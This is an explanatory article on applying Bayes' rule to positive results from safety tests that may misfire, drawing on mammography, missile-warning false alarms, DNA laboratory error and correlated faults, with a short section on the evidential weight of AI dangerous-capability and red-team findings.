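# How to weigh a positive test result when the test itself may misfire, in safety decisions

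## What a positive test result does and does not say

A safety test is a procedure for detecting a danger, such as a tumour on an X-ray, a missile in flight, or an ability in an AI system that could help someone build a weapon. The test is positive when it registers signs of that danger. Often the danger is real, but a harmless thing can produce the same signs, or the procedure itself can go wrong, and either can cause a false positive. Whoever has to act on the result usually can't tell which of these happened and has to reason with probabilities. The standard rule for doing so goes back to an essay by the British cleric Thomas Bayes, published posthumously in 1764.

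### Bayes' rule

The rule takes three numbers and returns a fourth. The prior is the probability of the danger before anyone takes the test result into account. Sensitivity (s) is the probability that a working test is positive when the danger is present. The working false-positive rate (f) is the probability that a test working as designed is positive when the danger is absent. Medical writers more often quote specificity, which is 1 − f. The number that comes out is the posterior, the probability of the danger once the result is in. For a positive result from a working test:

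posterior = (prior × s) / (prior × s + (1 − prior) × f)

The numerator is the probability that the danger is present and the test is positive. The denominator is the total probability of a positive test, whether or not the danger is present. The posterior is therefore the share of positive results that are correct, which physicians call the positive predictive value.

A second form of the rule uses odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

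posterior odds = prior odds × (s / f)

The factor s / f, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable a positive result is if the danger is present than if it is absent. If the ratio is 1, a positive result does not change the odds that the danger is present.

The odds form of Bayes' rule separates what people believed beforehand from what the test contributed. This is useful in a dispute because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) points out, two people who disagree about how probable a hypothesis was to begin with can still agree on how strongly it predicts the data. Any remaining disagreement then comes from their priors.

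### The mammography problem

The usual worked example is a breast-cancer screening problem that the physician David Eddy published in 1982. *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning* (Mandel, 2014) gives the figures. Of women aged forty who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. The task is to find the probability that a woman in this group with a positive mammogram has cancer.

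The prior is 0.01, the true positive rate s is 0.80 and the false positive rate f is 0.096. True positives make up 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008 of all cases and false positives make up 0.99 × 0.096 = 0.095, for a total of 0.103. The probability that a positive result is correct is 0.008 / 0.103 = 0.078, or about 7.8%. Most of the physicians Eddy asked said 70 to 80%.

The arithmetic is easier to follow as counts. Out of 1,000 women, rounding to whole persons:

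| | Positive mammogram | Negative mammogram | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No cancer | 95 | 895 | 990 |
| Total | 103 | 897 | 1,000 |

Of the 103 women in the first column, who tested positive, 8 have cancer. The test gives a false positive for fewer than one in ten healthy women, but there are 99 times as many healthy women as women with cancer, so false positives far outnumber true positives.

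The odds form gives the same answer. The prior odds of cancer are 1 to 99, and the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.096, or about 8.3. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of about 1 to 12, or a probability of 7.8%. A positive mammogram is fairly strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of cancer more than eightfold, but the woman still probably does not have cancer. A good deal of confusion about positive results comes from hearing only one of these facts. Two of the 897 women with a negative result have cancer, so a negative mammogram lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.2%.

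None of this depends much on the exact figures. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, an article on teaching people to read test results, uses a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 9%, and the probability of disease after a positive result is still only about 9%. The figures are also fairly close to those seen in practice, at least for a first screening. In the problem, about 10% of all women test positive. *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* reports that Germany's screening programme in 2011 called back 8.6% of the women who came for the first time, but only 3.2% of those who had come before.

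The answer does change with the prior. With the same mammogram, a prior of 0.1% gives a posterior of 0.8%, a prior of 10% gives 48%, and a prior of 50% gives 89%. The prior need not equal the published base rate, which is the frequency of the condition in some reference group. Mandel stresses that the prior is a person's probability given everything she knows before the result arrives. A woman with several risk factors for breast cancer would underestimate her danger if she started from the 1% for her age group. If those factors made 3% the right prior, her posterior would be about 20%. No reference group consists of people exactly like her, so choosing a prior is partly a matter of judgement.

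### A working test's errors and misfires

A false positive can arise in two ways, and the American missile-warning system produced examples of both. The first is when a test works properly but a harmless case resembles the dangerous one closely enough to set it off. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that in October 1960 a warning radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after detecting echoes from the moon. The radar was working, and it had detected a real object whose echoes resembled those of the missiles it was built to find. The same kind of error occurs when a benign lump looks like a tumour on a mammogram.

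On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet missile attack, meant for testing the computers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), ended up in the live warning display. On 3 June 1980, NORAD's computers again reported missiles that did not exist. The Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent chip. The computers routinely sent out messages listing zero missiles launched, and the fault turned some of the zeros into twos, so the display at Strategic Air Command showed 2 incoming missiles and then 200. According to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), President Carter's national security adviser, circulated two days after the June alarm, the warning sensors with direct lines to the command centres showed no sign of hostile missiles at any point.

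The events of 1979 and 1980 were misfires. A misfire is a fault in the testing procedure that can produce a positive result whether or not the danger is present. Swapping two patients' samples at a clinic is a misfire, and so is giving an exam to pupils who have seen the answer key. Refining what the test looks for does little to prevent such faults. A radar that could tell the moon from a missile would have prevented the alarm of 1960, but a better radar would not have helped in 1980, because the fault was in the computer downstream of the sensors.

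The error rate reported for a test often covers only the errors it makes when it works as intended. PCR, the usual laboratory test for the virus that causes COVID-19, copies traces of the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. Bustin (2024), in *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era*, separates two measures that are both called specificity. Analytical specificity measures whether the test confuses the virus with similar ones, which a good test should never do under laboratory conditions. Diagnostic specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative in actual use. It is lower, because most false positives in use come from cross-contamination while someone collects, handles or processes a sample, or from technical artefacts when the machine copies the genetic material. A test with perfect analytical specificity can therefore still give false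 positives. Similarly, the one-in-a-billion figure that a jury may hear about DNA evidence is the chance that an unrelated person shares the DNA profile, and it does not include the chance that the laboratory mixed up two tubes.

The omission has ordinary reasons. A developer can measure f by running the test many times on cases known to be harmless, under controlled conditions and with trained staff, but the frequency of misfires varies by site and by month because it depends on who runs the test and how hurried they are. *The Role of Surveillance Inspections in Reducing False-Positives of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Variants* describes a mass screening in China in which almost every participating laboratory reported false positives within nine days, mainly because of manual errors. The laboratory with the highest rate had staffed a mobile unit with researchers and with reserves from other health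 institutions, and poor training may have been to blame. It is also difficult to estimate the rate of a fault that has happened once and cannot be reproduced. NORAD's commander acknowledged that nobody could replicate the precise failure of 1979, and in 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that the suspect chip had not failed again under test.

After a positive result, the correct false-positive rate to use in Bayes' rule is the overall rate, which is the probability of a positive result when the danger is absent, including misfires. If the published rate, f, leaves out misfires, the posterior probability of danger will be too high.

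### What is different about safety decisions

Safety tests usually look for rare dangers, many of them much less common than the 1 in 100 prior in the mammography problem. Suppose the prior is 1 in 10,000 and the test is far better than the mammogram, with a sensitivity of 100% and a false-positive rate of 1%. A positive result then raises the probability of the danger to only about 1%. Rarity also makes the inputs to Bayes' rule harder to estimate. Epidemiologists can count breast cancers, but there was no record of Soviet missile attacks that could be used to estimate a base rate or to check how reliably the radars would detect one. In such a case the prior is a considered judgement, and reasonable people will disagree about it.

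Missing a real danger also does harm, often far more than a false alarm does, so a probability well below one half can be enough to justify some kinds of action. For example, a 7.8% chance of cancer justifies a further examination but not surgery.

The time available to check a positive result also matters. A woman with a positive mammogram can wait for further examination. In November 1979, Brzezinski received a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then a second reporting 2,200. According to Robert Gates, who had served on the National Security Council staff, Brzezinski knew that the president would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when a third call informed him that the other warning systems showed no launches. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had already taken off, the command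 post without the president aboard.

AI policy moves more slowly but faces a related difficulty, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

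### Dangerous-capability evaluations

Much of the evidence that AI developers do have comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as developing cyberattacks or helping to make a biological weapon. Developers use the results in applying their own safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must put stronger safeguards in place. OpenAI's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has two levels. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, while a "Critical" one brings a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. Bengio and colleagues describe such policies as if-then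 commitments. For instance, if a model can give novices meaningful help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, the developer tightens security and restricts how people can use the model. They add that the policies, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, seldom state a threshold as an explicit quantity of risk. A positive result in this setting is a finding that a model has reached a threshold or, in a weaker form that developers have also acted on, that the developer cannot rule this out. The model may have the ability, but it may instead have a lesser skill that the test cannot distinguish from it, or the test's answers may have been in its training data.

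## How a small chance of misfire limits the weight of a positive result

To include misfires in Bayes' rule, divide the runs of a test into two groups. With probability 1 − m the procedure works as designed, and the chance of a positive is s if the danger is present and f if it is absent. With probability m the procedure misfires. The chance of a positive is then some number k, the same whether or not the danger is present. Adding the two groups together gives:

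P(positive, if the danger is present) = (1 − m)s + mk

P(positive, if the danger is absent) = (1 − m)f + mk

The second line is the overall false-positive rate. Dividing the first line by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a positive result:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − m)s + mk] / [(1 − m)f + mk]

The term mk appears in both the numerator and the denominator, but it affects the denominator far more. The numerator is close to s with or without mk. In a precise test, f is tiny, so mk can make up almost the whole denominator.

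If engineers improve the working test until f is practically zero, the ratio approaches (1 − m)s/(mk) + 1, which is never more than 1 above s/(mk). Further precision in the working test can't raise this ceiling. Only making misfires rarer or less likely to come out positive can raise it much.

### A worked example

If a test never misses the danger (s = 1) and gives a false positive one time in a million when it works (f = 0.000001), its likelihood ratio is a million, provided it never misfires. If the procedure misfires in 1% of runs, always with a positive result (m = 0.01, k = 1), the numerator is still 1 but the denominator is just over 0.01, so the ratio is about 100. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the posterior after a positive result is then about 9%, compared with 99.9% using only the published error rate.

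The table gives the posterior for the same prior, with s and k still equal to 1, at several values of f and m.

| Working false-positive rate (f) | No misfires | m = 0.1% | m = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.1% | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 48% | 9.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 50% | 9.1% |

In the last column, cutting the working test's false-positive rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million raises the posterior by about a tenth of a percentage point. Cutting misfires from 1% to 0.1% raises it from 9% to 50%. Misfires hardly matter for a crude test. If 1% of examinations misfired, the posterior for the mammogram described earlier would fall from 7.8% to 7.2%.

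The value of k depends on the fault. If a clinic swaps two patients' samples, a healthy patient gets a false positive only if the other patient's sample is positive. For a rare disease, k is therefore small and the ceiling is high. For the faulty chip that caused the missile alarm of June 1980, k was close to 1.

### Laboratory error in DNA evidence

Lawyers and forensic scientists argued about this ceiling in the 1990s, over DNA evidence. Jurors usually heard the random match probability, which is the chance of a coincidental match, or f in the notation used here. On one afternoon of the O. J. Simpson trial in 1995, a witness gave at least 76 such figures, the smallest of them 1 in 1 trillion. Koehler, in *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence* (1996), objected that these were the wrong figures to give, because a court has only a laboratory's report of a match, and the laboratory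 may be mistaken.

Koehler and two colleagues estimated how often laboratories report false matches, using five sets of proficiency tests that dozens of laboratories took between 1988 and 1994. In a proficiency test, the organisers know which samples come from the same person, so they can count the false matches. The rate ranged from one in several hundred to one in several thousand. At those rates, even if laboratories never missed a true match, a reported match would have a likelihood ratio in the hundreds or thousands. That is still strong evidence, but the ratio is far below a trillion.

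Faults outside the laboratory also count if the hypothesis is broad enough to involve them. Simpson's lawyers alleged that the police had planted some of the blood. Koehler points out that for a juror who thought there was a 20% chance of this, the matching blood could have a likelihood ratio of at most 5 for whether Simpson had been at the crime scene, however well the laboratory did its work.

In 2003 William Thompson, Franco Taroni and Colin Aitken published a formula for the ratio of a reported match. With RMP for the random match probability and FPP for the probability that the laboratory reports a match between profiles that differ, it is:

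likelihood ratio = 1 / [RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP)]

The denominator covers the two ways an innocent person can match. Either he happens to share the profile, with probability RMP, or he does not share it and the laboratory wrongly reports that he does. The blog post *False positives in DNA identification 4* compares this with a formula from a 2018 book by Buckleton, Bright and Taylor. The book's formula separates the chance of an error from the chance that an error leads to a reported match. The 2003 formula is the special case in which every error leads to a reported match. The book's formula is the misfire formula above with s = 1 and f = RMP.

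Thompson and his co-authors worked out the posterior odds that the suspect is the source of the sample in a range of cases. These are their results, given as odds to 1, for a profile that one person in a billion has.

| Prior odds | FPP = 0 | FPP = 1 in 10,000 | FPP = 1 in 1,000 | FPP = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2 billion | 20,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 1 to 10 | 100 million | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
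| 1 to 100 | 10 million | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 million | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

Prior odds of 2 to 1 that the suspect is the source might describe a typical sexual-assault case, since DNA testing clears about a third of the suspects in such cases. With those odds, a reported match leaves little doubt, even if the laboratory is sloppy. Odds of 1 to 1,000 describe a "cold hit", where the police found the suspect by searching a database and have almost no other evidence against him. Most published estimates of the false-positive probability at the time lay between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. If the probability is 1 in 100, the suspect in a cold-hit case is probably not the source, even when the laboratory reports that he matches a profile found in only one person in a billion.

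### The false positive fallacy

Courts in many American jurisdictions refused to admit a DNA match without a sound estimate of the random match probability, but none had rejected one for lacking an estimate of laboratory error. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken attribute this partly to what they call the false positive fallacy. An analyst who believes that her laboratory falsely reports a match in only 1% of comparisons between different profiles may conclude that any match it reports is 99% certain to be real. But the 1% is the probability of a reported match when the profiles differ. The court needs the probability that the profiles differ when the laboratory has reported a match, which also depends on the prior odds. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and a false-positive probability of 1 in 100, a reported match has about a 9% chance of being real.

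The false positive fallacy resembles the better-known prosecutor's fallacy, in which someone hears that one person in a million matches a profile and concludes that the odds are a million to one against the defendant's innocence. Both come from ignoring the prior. The false positive fallacy may be easier to fall into, because a 1% error rate sounds too small to worry about.

False matches have also sent people to prison. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of raping a child, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had not fully separated the victim's DNA from the rapist's, and the mixture looked like Durham's genotype. Later tests excluded him, and he left prison in 1997.

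### The Phantom of Heilbronn

The best-known misfire in forensic DNA work produced a suspect who did not exist. Over more than fifteen years, police in Germany, Austria and France found the same woman's DNA at about 40 crime scenes. The crimes ranged from restaurant break-ins to the shooting of a policewoman in Heilbronn in 2007, and BBC News' *'DNA bungle' haunts German police* (2009) reports that investigators had connected the woman to six murders. Her profile was also found on the burned body of a male asylum-seeker in France, according to a leaflet from ISO, the international standards body.

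In March 2009 officials announced that the DNA belonged to an innocent woman who worked for a Bavarian packaging company that helped make the police's cotton swabs. Fox News' *Germany DNA blunder led to years long search for phantom killer* reports that officials examined 96 unused swabs and found traces of her DNA on seven. One manufacturer said it had intended its swabs for medical use, not for analysis. *16 Years of Following False Clues*, from the German metrology institute PTB, reports that the search took nearly 20,000 working hours and cost about 25 million euros.

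The laboratories had read the profile correctly every time, so a more discriminating DNA test would only have identified the packaging worker with greater certainty. If swabs in the field had carried her DNA as often as the 96 in the sample, police would have had a 7% chance of finding her profile at a scene she had never visited, and the likelihood ratio for one match would have been at most about 14. The real contamination rate was presumably much lower, since police must have used very many swabs in those years. The forty matches did little to confirm one another, because the same fault could have produced them all.

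Smaller contamination incidents are fairly common. *Toward a European standard for elimination DNA databases* (Nogel, 2026) cites an Austrian count of 347 incidents in about 46,000 trace samples over 17 years, or 0.75%. Laboratories find many of them by comparing crime-scene profiles with a database of police and laboratory staff, though this would not have caught contamination by a packaging worker. *Forensic DNA elimination databases in Europe* (Nogel, Pádár and Kovács, 2025) reports that such checks had led the United Kingdom to delete 2,145 crime-scene profiles from its national database by April 2023.

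Far fewer errors lead to a false match in a report. *Framework for Registration, Classification and Evaluation of errors* (Kloosterman, 2014) reports that staff at the Netherlands Forensic Institute logged 2,190 quality issues in 472,127 DNA analyses from 2008 to 2012. That is about 1 in 200, though the log also includes clerical slips and suggestions for improvement. The institute knew of 21 wrong conclusions that had reached the authorities. Seven of them involved a false match, or about one known false match per 67,000 analyses. Kloosterman expects a significant number of wrong conclusions to stay undetected, so the true rate is higher. Even the known rate would keep the likelihood ratio far below the billions that juries hear.

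### Whether an average error rate applies to a particular case

Many forensic scientists reject this use of error rates. *Ensuring High Standards of Laboratory Performance*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1996 report on DNA evidence, argues that a court must decide whether the laboratory made a critical error in the case at hand, and that an average error rate across laboratories and years does not answer that question. The risk depends on the number of samples, the analyst's skill and how much of the work was repeated, and no simple equation turns these into a probability.

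The committee also doubted that anyone could measure the average error rate. A laboratory that passed 1,000 proficiency tests without a mistake could still have an error rate as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence limit, and no laboratory takes that many tests. Past errors may also be a poor guide, because laboratories correct their causes. The American company Cellmark made two false matches in 125 test samples in 1988 and 1989, changed its procedures, and made none in the next 450. The committee concluded that combining error rates with match probabilities is inappropriate, and that a defendant who suspects a mistake should have the sample retested.

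The Dutch institute publishes its error rates and takes much the same view of them. *Error rates in forensic DNA analysis* (2014), which Kloosterman wrote with two colleagues, calls the published rates "irrelevant in the context of a particular case". It recommends case-specific probabilities of undetected error instead, which the laboratory should report separately from the match probability if the court requests them or there are signs of an error.

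Koehler replies that the average error rate is the right place to start. About half of marriages end in divorce, and a couple shouldn't ignore that figure because they are devoted, since most newlyweds are. Similarly, almost any laboratory can point to an experienced analyst or a double-checked result, but not every laboratory can be better than average. Koehler would accept a lower rate for a laboratory with data showing that its precautions reduce mistakes. A short run of clean tests is not enough, since ten error-free tests are compatible with any error rate from 0 to 26%, and a hundred are compatible with any rate up to 3%.

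Retesting helps, but less than the committee suggests. It can't detect contamination that occurred before the sample was divided, and a second analyst may repeat a misreading like the one in Durham's case. Sometimes the first test uses up the material, leaving none to retest.

Koehler has the stronger argument on whether m belongs in the calculation. The committee's points bear on the value of m, and they justify giving Cellmark a lower figure in 1994 than in 1989, though by the committee's own method 450 clean tests are still compatible with an error rate of 0.66%. They don't justify leaving m out, which amounts to setting it to zero, because according to the chapter itself laboratories can never reduce the error rate to zero. Reporting the two probabilities separately lets jurors see where the doubt comes from, but they still have to combine them. If the chance of coincidence is 1 in a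 billion and the chance of error is, say, 1 in 1,000, the sum is almost exactly 1 in 1,000.

### When the misfire probability is uncertain

Usually nobody knows the misfire probability m precisely. This is less of an obstacle for a single result, because Bayes' rule needs only the probability of a positive when the danger is absent, which is the overall false-positive rate averaged over the possible values of m, weighted by their probabilities. But this average can be very different from the most probable rate.

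Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that a procedure is sound and misfires once in 10,000 runs. She gives a 10% chance to a serious defect that makes it misfire in 20% of runs. Let s and k be 1 and f be negligible. The expected false-positive rate is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.02, so the likelihood ratio is about 50. If she had used only her best guess of 1 in 10,000, the ratio would have been 10,000. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the posterior is 4.7%, where the best guess would have given 91%. Nearly all of the expected rate comes from the 10% chance of a defect. A positive result should also change her opinion of the procedure, but the calculation for the first result already allows for that.

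Averaging the likelihood ratios instead is a mistake. The ratio is 10,000 if the procedure is sound and 5 if it is defective, and their weighted average is about 9,000, which is far too high. The correct method averages the denominators before dividing.

By the same reasoning, a clean record supports only a limited claim of precision. Someone who starts by treating every false-positive rate from 0 to 1 as equally probable should expect a rate of 1/(n + 2) after n tests on harmless cases without a false alarm. After 100 clean tests, the expected rate is about 1%, which supports a ratio of about 100. Supporting a ratio of a million would take about a million clean tests, or another good reason to think that faults are rare. Such reasons often exist, and an evaluator who has them can start from a more favourable assumption, but she should be able to say what they are.

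### Red-team findings about AI models

The same limit applies to red-teaming, in which testers try to get an AI model to do something harmful. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) defines an evaluation's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result, under a fixed testing budget, can change the odds that risk is elevated rather than acceptable. Results that point towards danger and results that point towards safety have separate ceilings. Both ceilings depend on how the evaluators obtain their observations, and rescoring or combining the observations afterwards cannot raise either.

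Most of Kaur's analysis concerns clean results, but it also covers harmful outputs that testers get from a model and then reproduce. Let ε be the probability that the procedure yields such a finding when the model is incapable of producing the output. If the procedure would always succeed with a capable model, the finding has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε in favor of the model being capable. This is the same ceiling as in the DNA case, with ε as the overall false-positive rate. If ε is 5%, the ratio is 20, which raises a prior of 10% to 69% and a prior of 1% to only 17%. If the procedure would succeed with only 60% of capable models, the ratio falls to 0.6/ε.

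Kaur warns against applying the figure 1/ε to a different question. Suppose evaluators run 520 prompts to find out whether a model responds harmfully to 0.1% of such prompts or to 0.05%. One harmful response favors the higher rate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.54, even if the same response leaves little doubt that the model can produce such an output.

The weight of a successful attack depends on how much more often the procedure succeeds against a dangerous model than against an acceptable one. Red teams often report the share of attempts that elicit harm, but a high share does not by itself make a finding stronger. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time with dangerous models and 10% of the time with acceptable ones, a success has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the rate for acceptable models is 85% instead, the ratio is 1.06, and a success is almost no evidence that the model is dangerous.

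In practice, ε is hard to estimate. Evaluators can measure how often a procedure detects a real ability by running it on a reference model known to have that ability, although Kaur notes that laboratories almost never report the result. Measuring how often the procedure gives a positive on an acceptable model is harder, because someone first has to establish that the model is acceptable. Kaur's own rates are only illustrative. Evaluators who can't estimate the false-positive rate can try to set an upper bound on it, which gives a lower bound on the weight of a positive result. Reproducing the output rules out a one-off accident, but a grader that mistakes a useless recipe for a working one may well do so again.

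## When repeated positive results share the same fault

The natural response to a doubtful positive is to run the test again. If the runs are independent, meaning that a false alarm or miss on one doesn't change the chance of another on the next, their likelihood ratios multiply. A positive from a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 has a likelihood ratio of 18. Two independent positives give a combined ratio of 18 × 18 = 324, three give 5,832, and ten give more than 3 trillion.

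Few real procedures deserve such figures, because repeated runs usually share an instrument, a computer program or a batch of supplies. One defect in any of these can make all the runs positive together. Let c be the probability of such a shared fault, and suppose that it turns every run positive whether or not the danger is present. Otherwise, with probability 1 − c, the runs are independent. The likelihood ratio of n positives in a row is then:

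likelihood ratio = [(1 − c)sⁿ + c] / [(1 − c)fⁿ + c]

With one run (k = 1), this is the formula for a single misfiring test. The table shows the effect of additional positives when s = 0.9, f = 0.05 and c = 0.01.

| Positives in a row | Ratio if runs are independent | Ratio with a 1% chance of a shared fault | Posterior with the fault, from a prior of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 | 1.5% |
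| 2 | 324 | 65 | 6.1% |
| 3 | 5,832 | 72 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 3.6 trillion | 36 | 3.4% |
| 20 | more than 10²⁵ | 13 | 1.3% |

The second positive result strengthens the evidence considerably, and the third adds very little. Each positive after the third lowers the ratio, and nineteen in a row are weaker evidence than a single positive.

The ratio falls because its numerator shrinks. If the danger is absent, a working test gives three false positives in a row only once in 8,000 series, so the fault causes nearly all such runs. The denominator is then already close to c, and further positives can't push it below c. If the danger is present, a working test still misses it one time in ten, so it has a 35% chance of ten detections in a row and a 12% chance of twenty. The longer an unbroken run gets, the more likely it is to come from the fault, which is equally probable with or without the danger.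 If a working test never missed (s = 1), the ratio would climb to 1/c, here 100, and stay there.

For the same reason, a negative among the positives can strengthen the case. Suppose the fault makes each run positive 99% of the time instead of always. Ten positives out of ten then have a likelihood ratio of about 39, but nine out of ten have a ratio of about 420, because a working procedure is much more likely than a faulty one to produce a single negative.

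### "Too good to be true"

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect in a slightly more general model, where a hidden and usually improbable failure state changes how often the test comes out positive. Their introductory example is a Roman pot dug up in Britain, equally likely to be British or Italian. A laboratory test looks for a trace element in British clay and is wrong 30% of the time in either direction. But 1% of pots, half of them British, come from makers who added the element themselves, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. If every test comes back positive, the probability that the pot is British rises to about 95% after five tests and then falls back towards 50%.

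The paper's main example is the police line-up. In an earlier experiment, witnesses to a simulated crime failed to pick out the culprit 48% of the time. When the culprit was absent, 80% of witnesses still picked somebody. Gunn and colleagues assume that these witnesses choose at random among six people, which gives an innocent suspect a 13% chance of being chosen. They then suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that each witness to a biased line-up picks the suspect 90% of the time. If the probability of guilt starts at 50%, three unanimous witnesses raise it to about 94%, but no number of witnesses raises it to 95%. With thirteen unanimous witnesses, it falls back to about 52%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses give a lower probability than three.

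Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to a rule of ancient Jewish law. In capital cases the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges, could convict by a majority of at least two, but according to the Talmud, a defendant whom the judges unanimously find guilty is acquitted. Assuming a 1% chance of biased proceedings and error rates taken from research on modern juries, the model gives a probability of guilt of about 59% after a vote of 23 to 0, and about 99% after a vote of 20 to 3. Gunn and colleagues concede that judges who confer don't vote independently. They also quote the Talmud's reason for the rule, that sentencing must wait until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. This reason is procedural, and reading a statistical one into it is a stretch.

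The final example comes from cryptography, where a program often has to check that a large number is prime. The Rabin–Miller test always passes a prime and passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so engineers repeat it until the calculated chance of error is 2⁻¹²⁸. However, a memory error could flip one bit of the program and make it accept every number. Using Google's data on memory faults, the paper estimates the probability of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for a program that stays in memory for a month. After 21 rounds, such a fault is already more probable than a working program mistakenly passing a composite number every time, so further rounds barely reduce the risk of error. The true risk is more than 2⁸⁰ times the calculated one. Memory that detects and corrects errors removes most of this difference.

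### Gelman's objection

The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in a blog post, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*. A news report had said that as more witnesses agree, they become less likely to be right, until they are no more reliable than a random guess. Gelman did not believe this and suspected that the result depended heavily on an assumption of independence. He also found no data on actual police line-ups in the paper. He thought the mathematics was interesting and somewhat relevant to real problems, but was disturbed by how readily people applied it to particular cases.

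He is right about the line-up numbers. Gunn and colleagues took the witnesses' error rates from an experiment, but they assumed the 1% bias rate and the 90% identification rate. The probability falls after three witnesses because the model assumes that witnesses to a fair line-up err independently, which soon makes unanimity suspicious. Real witnesses may all have seen the same blond hair, and their agreement would then be unsurprising in a fair line-up too. As a reader of the blog pointed out, a conspicuous feature can mislead everyone without any police misconduct. If all the witnesses are right or wrong together, ten provide exactly as much evidence as one, and the probability does not change after the first.

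The comparison with a random guess is also misleading. As the testimony loses weight, the probability returns to its starting value, which was 50% in the model. If other evidence had already made guilt 90% probable, it would return to 90%. Gunn and colleagues discuss two further variations. If 80% of the contaminated pots were British, the probability would settle at 80%. If the test kept a little of its accuracy on contaminated pots, the probability would fall for a while and then climb towards certainty, because enough results from even a poor test provide strong evidence.

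Suppose that, when the danger is absent, there is a probability c of a fault that makes every run positive. The chance of n positives without the danger is then at least c, and the chance with the danger is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/c. This limit holds for any number of runs, however they depend on one another. An evaluator who gives such a fault a 1% chance should therefore never let repeated positives alone multiply her odds of danger by more than 100. Whether ten positives should leave her less confident than three depends on how often a working test would miss the danger and whether its misses are independent, which she may well not know.

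### Whether varied evidence is better

The ceiling applies to repetitions of one procedure. With the table's figures, six positives from one procedure have a ratio of about 54, while three positives from each of two procedures with separate faults have a ratio of 72 × 72, or about 5,200. This agrees with the variety-of-evidence thesis, an old maxim in the philosophy of science that evidence from independent sources confirms a hypothesis more than the same amount of evidence from one source.

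The thesis has exceptions. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), compared a second positive from the same instrument with one from a new instrument. In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability r, in which case it always gives the right answer. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive with probability a regardless of the facts. When both reports concern the same testable consequence of the hypothesis, two instruments are better than one exactly when:

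1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0

The exceptions arise only if both r and a are below one half. Suppose the instruments test the hypothesis directly, and each has a 20% chance of being reliable (r) and, if unreliable, a 10% chance of giving a positive (a). One positive has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. A second positive from the same instrument raises the combined ratio to 26, but one from a new instrument raises it only to about 12. An unreliable instrument that gives positives at random, and only 10% of the time, is unlikely to give two, so the repeat is good evidence that the first instrument works. A positive from a new instrument leaves more doubt about whether either instrument works.

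By contrast, if a faulty instrument always gives a positive (a = 1), repeating the test on the same instrument adds nothing. When each instrument has a 99% chance of being reliable, one positive has a likelihood ratio of 100, and a positive from a second instrument raises it to 10,000.

Bovens and Hartmann also found that when one instrument checks different predictions of a hypothesis, a second positive can weaken the support for that hypothesis. Suppose each of two predictions has a 30% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The instrument has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives positives 90% of the time. A positive on one prediction is 1.26 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, but positives on both are only 1.11 times as likely. Neither prediction was likely to hold even if the hypothesis was true, so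 two positives mostly suggest that the instrument is unreliable.

The range of exceptions depends on how instruments fail. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, argues that unreliable sources are often systematically biased rather than random. The thesis holds again for biased sources, although complications return when sources can be partly independent. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that an unreliable source provides no relevant information in either of these models. Its own model allows for random error in reliable instruments and for bias that only partly determines the result.

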